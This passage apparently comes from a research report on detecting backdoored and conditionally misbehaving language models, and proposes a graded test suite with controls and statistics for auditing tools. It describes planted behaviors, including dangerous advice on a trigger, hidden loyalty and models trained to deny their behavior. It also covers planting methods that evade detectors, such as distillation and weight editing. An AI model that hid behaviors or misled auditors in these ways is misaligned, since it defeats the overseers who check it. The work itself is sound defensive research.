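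These features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one of the features reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels, and by 79% for another that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. Amplifying features on prompts without a trigger often produced the hidden behavior too. That is weaker evidence, because amplifying a direction from a general defection probe made the model reverse sentiment labels on every prompt without a trigger, yet suppressing that direction hardly affected the backdoor.

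To detect backdoors, the researchers trained a classifier on features from the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC, averaged over backdoors including the one it was trained on, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature averaged 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would have to know which feature was best for a given backdoor.

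Transfer was uneven for the country backdoor. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one version of the classifier had an AUROC of 0.49, while a defection probe built with Anthropic's recipe had 0.81. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the same kind of classifier had 0.87 and the probe had 0.16. Someone who tested both detectors on only one of these models would have chosen the worse detector for the other model.

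The planting method also mattered. The classifier's AUROC was 0.76 when the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor in a Qwen model by fine-tuning, but 0.52 when they planted it in the same model by editing the weights directly. Even the best single feature did no better on the edited version. The trigger prompts were available in both cases, so the failure was not caused by difficulty finding the trigger.

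Mahmoud and colleagues also tried an inductive backdoor, where a model generalizes from a pattern in its training data to subjects the data never covered. They trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for instance by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. None of the five shared features responded strongly, and none reliably suppressed the behavior. Only two features controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This backdoor is probably the study's closest example of a conditional behavior that a model picks up by accident, and a detector built on the shared features would miss it.

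## What a validation suite graded by difficulty should contain

To learn whether an auditing tool works on conditional behaviors, a developer needs test models that range from misbehaving all the time to misbehaving only in situations an auditor would almost never create. Nobody has published a suite that covers this range, though several groups have proposed parts of one. The design below combines their ideas with three untested proposals: levels for each kind of difficulty, families of test models with always-on and conditional versions of the same behavior, and a list of the claims each result would support.

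### Published proposals

Abad and colleagues give the most general advice, in eight recommendations based on their review of how backdoor defenses are tested. They recommend testing a few attacks of different kinds rather than many similar ones, and reporting results for simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks as well as for clean models. Most of the work they reviewed concerns images, so their categories don't cover conditions such as a topic or a kind of user.

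Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models whose behaviors were planted in many ways, and matching and reporting expression rates as a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues focus more on the quality of each model organism. Researchers in all 11 earlier projects they compared measured how often the planted behavior appeared, but only four projects included a full measure of general knowledge, and none included a full measure of conversational quality.

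The benchmark that Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* is probably the closest to a graded suite. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, varying the trigger, the attacker's objective, the base model and the share of poisoned data. They also trained some models to match a clean model's activations on poisoned prompts. But their benchmark is about attackers, and they assume the defender knows the attacker's objective.

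Some of these proposals conflict. Abad and colleagues want worst cases, while Wang and colleagues want organisms that stay close to normal models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* offers a way to reconcile them by separating severity (how strongly and reliably the organism shows the behavior) from realism. Severe organisms are useful for testing safeguards, and realistic ones for learning how a behavior arises. An auditing suite needs organisms that are hard to catch but otherwise work like normal models, because a damaged model could make the test too easy or too hard.

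### Axes and levels

The table lists seven properties that can make a hidden behavior harder to find. The levels are proposals, and a builder could reasonably choose other cutoffs.

| Axis | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger frequency | Every prompt (always on) | 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically never |
| Kind of condition | Fixed string | Topic | Two conditions together | Situation the model has to infer |
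| Expression rate | Above 90% | About 50% | About 10% | |
| Conspicuousness | Obvious in one answer | Visible to an expert in one answer | Visible when comparing two answers | Visible only in an average over many answers |
| Planting method | Invented documents | Example conversations | Preference pairs mixed into ordinary training | Distillation from another planted model |
| Willingness to confess | Admits it when asked | Admits it only under pressure, such as prefilling | Denies it under every standard method | |
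| Auditor knowledge | The behavior and its condition | The behavior | The general type of behavior | Only that the model may be hiding something |

The levels don't always get harder from left to right. For example, a fixed string is almost impossible to find by questioning, but a gradient search may find it more easily than it would find a topic.

The frequency levels follow from the elicitation formula, under which the earlier example audit of 2,100 prompts would succeed at level B but probably fail at level C. Because trigger frequency depends on the auditor's prompts, the builder has to measure it on a fixed pool and can adjust it by adding triggered prompts. An investigator agent writes its own prompts, so the builder should record how often they met the trigger condition, to distinguish an agent that never reached the behavior from one that saw it and didn't recognize it.

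The suite should vary expression rate independently because its effect is still unclear. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks that appeared more often were generally easier to detect, but they were comparing different quirks. They suggest training each quirk at several rates to isolate the effect.

Conspicuousness is the hardest to measure. One option is to show triggered answers to a reader who doesn't know the behavior and count how many they read before noticing it. Another, for models that write out their reasoning, comes from Wang and colleagues, who counted how often the medical models openly used the patient's sex, age or race to justify a biased answer. This share correlated at 0.79 with an auditor's success when the auditor could only question the model.

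Distillation seems to be a good choice for the suite's hardest planting method. When Szablewski and colleagues distilled models from a teacher that had learned its quirk through separate preference training, activation oracles identified the quirk only 6.0% of the time. That rate is lower than for their integrated models, which took far more resources to make.

### Matched families

A matched family is a set of models with the same planted behavior that differ on one axis at a time. As an invented example, take a model that discourages users from seeking a second opinion. One version does this with everyone, and others do it only in the following situations:

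- The prompt contains a certain string.
- The user asks about pets.
- The user asks about pets and mentions being retired.
- The model can infer that the user lives alone, although the user never says so.

If all versions share a base model, planting method and expression rate, a tool that finds the first version but misses the last has most likely failed because of the condition. To compare kinds of condition without changing the trigger frequency, the builder would adjust the prompt pool so that each condition applies to one prompt in 100.

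AuditBench doesn't allow this comparison, and Szablewski and colleagues matched their models only to compare planting methods. This section proposes applying the same matching to the other axes.

Suppose each family starts with a model whose planted behavior is triggered by a topic, learned from example conversations, and easy on the other axes. Changing one axis at a time then takes 17 models per family, compared with nearly 1,900 for every combination. Varying what the auditor knows requires only different instructions, not extra models. Twenty families would need 340 planted models, about as many as in the benchmark that Hughes and colleagues built and far fewer than in TrojAI's collection.

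Perfect matching may be impossible because some behaviors take much more training to plant than others. Lamerton and Roger used the same fine-tuning set-up to teach a model to write "I love" and the politician's name after a fixed phrase. The model did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behavior, but a complex condition might also need more training. Matching expression rates may therefore require different amounts of training, which can leave different traces. For at least a few families, a second set with equal training and different expression rates would be worth making.

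Changing one axis at a time also can't show how difficulties combine. On AuditBench's document-trained models, an automated tool that has the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. On conversation-trained models, the automated tools' gains were smaller and largely disappeared with the stronger training. The effect of one axis can therefore depend on the level of another, so the suite needs a few models that are hard in several ways at once. For one of them, the builder could use distillation to plant a subtle behavior that depends on an inferred situation, then train the model to deny it. If a tool handles each difficulty separately but fails on this model, the combination is probably the cause.

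### Why one difficulty score misleads

The order of difficulty among models can change with the tool, so a single difficulty score for each model is not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues report how often their investigator agent identified two of the AuditBench behaviors, with 64 runs for each.

| Behavior | Plain chat | With summaries from Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
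| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

Deference looks much harder to find than concern for animals with plain chat, but slightly easier with Petri's summaries. A difficulty score based on plain chat would therefore rank the two behaviors in the wrong order for an auditor who uses Petri.

Backdoors in image classifiers show the same problem. Abad and colleagues point out that the WaNet attack is hard to detect in the image but not in the network's internal features, while the reverse is true of the Adap-blend attack. Which attack is harder to detect therefore depends on whether the detector examines the image or the features. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed measured how well the attacks were hidden.

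A published suite should therefore give each model's level on every axis instead of a total. Developers could still call a model hard for a particular tool, as long as they name the tool.

### Controls

A high detection rate can have several explanations besides a good detector, and a low one can mean that the builder never planted the behavior properly. The table lists the controls for these possibilities.

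| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Clean models | The tool flags almost every model. |
| Benign fine-tunes, trained on the same prompts with normal answers | The tool detects fine-tuning or its subject, not misbehavior. |
| Near-miss prompts | The model or the tool responds to anything resembling the trigger. |
| Wrong-condition prompts | The model or the tool responds to any condition of that type, such as any politician. |
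| A check that the behavior appears | The tool missed a behavior that the model doesn't have. |
| A sequestered set with new conditions and planting methods | The developer tuned the tool to the suite. |

Near-miss and wrong-condition prompts test for different errors. In the example about pets and retirement, a near miss would be a retired user asking about gardening. A wrong-condition prompt would be a student asking about cars, which also pairs a kind of user with a topic, but not the planted pair. The builder should include some cases very close to the real condition. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without any counterexamples, it also favored some other politicians, mainly those with similar politics to the chosen one. A test that used only the politician's opponents would have made the loyalty look more precise than it was.

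The prompts used to check that the behavior appears should come from a different source than the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained on conversations written by two language models and tested on conversations from a third. Their AI judge agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. In the other five, the judge marked the behavior as present and the human did not, so their expression rates are probably slightly too high.

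The suite should measure leakage in the finished model, because leakage can change a lot during training. In the fixed-phrase experiment, the model gave the planted response to 21% of prompts without the phrase after about 1,000 training examples, and to only 1% after 16,000. If the researchers had stopped training when the backdoor first became reliable, it would have been much easier to detect.

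The builder should also check for training text that the model repeats by accident. Arcadia Alignment generated 18,584 texts with the smaller, document-trained Qwen versions of the AuditBench models. The fictional model PRISM-4 or its fictional maker came up in 15.2% of them, though the prompts mentioned neither. In a comment on Arcadia's post, independent researchers report using such leaks as a detector. They generate many texts with the suspect model and pick out those that are much more predictable to it than to a trusted model. Given the top-ranked texts, an auditor found the hidden behavior 73% of the time on AuditBench, and nearly always in the document-trained models.

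Arcadia Alignment also reports that the organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences. Commenters dispute how serious this damage is. One argues that the organisms are still reasonable assistants for most purposes, but agrees that their quirks are too prominent for testing auditors. The text leak is the bigger concern here, since a model that is good at hiding something would not recite it. A builder could run the independent researchers' method on every organism and keep any that it exposes out of the hard levels.

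A suite should score finding the behavior and finding its trigger condition separately, because many inputs besides the planted trigger may cause the same misbehavior. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of individual words on models with a planted trigger for harmful compliance, many other words also made the models comply. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the words tried. Standard prompt optimization found inputs that produced the behavior but never found the planted trigger, while a method that also measures how a word affects the weights responsible for refusal recovered it 42% of the time. The suite should also run the same search on clean models to measure how many inputs cause the misbehavior when no trigger has been planted.

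The sequestered set should contain whole families of behaviors, conditions and planting methods that the tool's developers have never seen. TrojAI withheld its test models, but they came from the same process as the published ones. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviors, and their final results include those six. Ideally, a separate team would build the sequestered set, because people tend to reuse their own ideas.

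### Reporting results

The developer should report each result with the false-positive rate at which it was obtained. The developer would choose an acceptable rate, set the threshold on one group of clean models and benign fine-tunes, and measure the actual rate on another. An investigator agent has to be allowed to answer "no hidden behavior." Results for clean models and benign fine-tunes should be reported separately, because a tool may flag none of the clean models but every benign fine-tune.

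Detection rates should be listed by level, with an interval that reflects the number of organisms. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a tool finds k of n organisms and p = k/n, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 20 behaviors, each planted in an always-on and a conditional version.

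| Group | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Conditional | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Combined | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40% to 69% |

The combined figure is misleading because its interval excludes both groups' detection rates. It also depends on how many models of each kind the developer included. With 80 always-on models and 20 conditional ones, the same two detection rates would give a combined figure of 76%, although the tool would be no better.

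Matched families make the comparison stronger. Since the tool found 18 of the always-on versions and only four of the conditional ones, there must be at least 14 behaviors for which it found the always-on version and missed the conditional one. If there were exactly 14 such behaviors and none with the opposite result, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

A tool that detects none of 20 conditional models could still have a true detection rate of up to 16%. (The 14% limit given earlier for 20 responses without a false alarm is slightly lower because it is one-sided.) The same limit applies to false positives, so a tool that flags none of 20 clean models could still flag about one in six. To lower this limit to 5%, a developer needs at least 73 clean models without a false alarm.

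The sample size for these intervals is the number of organisms, not the number of runs. Suppose a developer tests each of the 20 conditional models 16 times, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs, and the tool finds the same four models every time and never finds the others. Counting runs gives 64 successes out of 320 and an interval of 16% to 25%, which looks much more precise than the 8% to 42% from counting models. But the extra runs only confirm which four models the tool can find, and provide no information about whether it would find a 21st.

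In general, m runs on each of n organisms are worth about

nm / [1 + (m - 1)ρ]

independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same organism. When ρ is 1, as in this example, 320 runs are worth only 20. Repeated runs are still useful for tools with random results, because they give a better estimate for each organism. The developer can then average the runs for each organism and calculate the interval from those averages.

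Even model organisms may not be fully independent samples. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviors, all planted in the same base model, so a claim about how a tool will do on new behaviors rests on 14 examples.

### What claim each level supports

The table shows which claim each result supports. Each claim applies only to behaviors planted in similar ways and assumes that the tool also passed the controls.

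| Result | What a developer could claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Finds always-on behaviors | The tool can recognize misbehavior that ordinary prompts bring out. | Whether it finds anything conditional |
| Recognizes conditional behavior when given the trigger | The tool may work as a monitor of a deployed model. | Whether an auditor could find the trigger |
| Finds behaviors that one prompt in 100 triggers | The tool is useful against broad conditions. | Whether it finds narrow or combined conditions |
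| Finds behaviors that one prompt in 10,000 triggers, across several kinds of condition | The tool can find some conditions that random questioning would probably miss. | Whether it handles new planting methods |
| Does equally well on the sequestered set | The tool isn't limited to the conditions and methods its developers knew. | Whether it finds behaviors that nobody planted |
| Fails at any level | A clean result says little about behaviors at that level. | Whether a better version would succeed |

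The last row matters most to an auditor who has found nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a conditional behavior, and the tool flags 5% of clean models. If the tool detects 20% of conditional behaviors, a negative result lowers the chance only to 8.6%. An auditor who used the combined detection rate of 55% would estimate 5%, and one who used the detection rate for always-on behaviors would estimate about 1%.

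Success on the hardest organisms doesn't guarantee success on a real model. *Three types of model organism*, a post that classifies organisms by purpose, includes AuditBench among its "worst-case" organisms. These are meant to be harder to deal with than any real model, so that a technique that works on them will also work in practice. But Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, warn that their narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to audit than models whose behavior develops more gradually. A developer would need separate evidence that an organism is harder than the real case before using it as an upper limit on difficulty.

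### Two objections

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defense that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones, so there is little point in building hard cases for it. This is a good reason to run the easy levels first, since they take few resources and will eliminate many tools. However, the argument applies only to tools that fail, and gives no reason to trust those that pass.

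Some tools, such as activation-matched fine-tuning, would fail an easy first test because they aren't meant for always-on behaviors. Developers should therefore specify in advance which difficulty levels their tool is for, and only a failure at one of those levels should eliminate it.

A first test also has to check whether a tool can reveal the planted behavior, because a tool that only flags the model might give the auditor nothing to investigate. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for a related benchmark, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

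The more serious objection is that no suite can cover conditions nobody has thought of. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender cannot protect against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. A model already contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

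The point about harmless rules is convincing, so the suite needs benign fine-tunes. The claim about traces is too strong for the model organisms that researchers have tested, many of which had readable traces on unrelated text, but it could be true of a better-made backdoor. The suite can test how much knowing the objective helps by varying what the auditor is told.

Even a sequestered test set contains only conditions that its builders thought of, and no test can remove that limit. A developer can still measure how well a tool handles an unfamiliar kind of condition by withholding one kind during development. If a tool developed on behaviors triggered by strings and topics finds 80% of new examples but only 30% of behaviors triggered by an inferred situation, it will probably also do worse on other unfamiliar kinds of condition, though nobody can say by how much.

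When a company discovers a conditional behavior that nobody planted, like Claude's more optimistic forecasts for possible Anthropic investors, it could keep that version of the model and let outside developers test their tools on it. These would be the only model organisms in the suite whose conditions no researcher had chosen, so adding them could gradually make the suite less dependent on its builders' imagination. Such cases would be few, though, and they would favor behaviors that somebody had already noticed.
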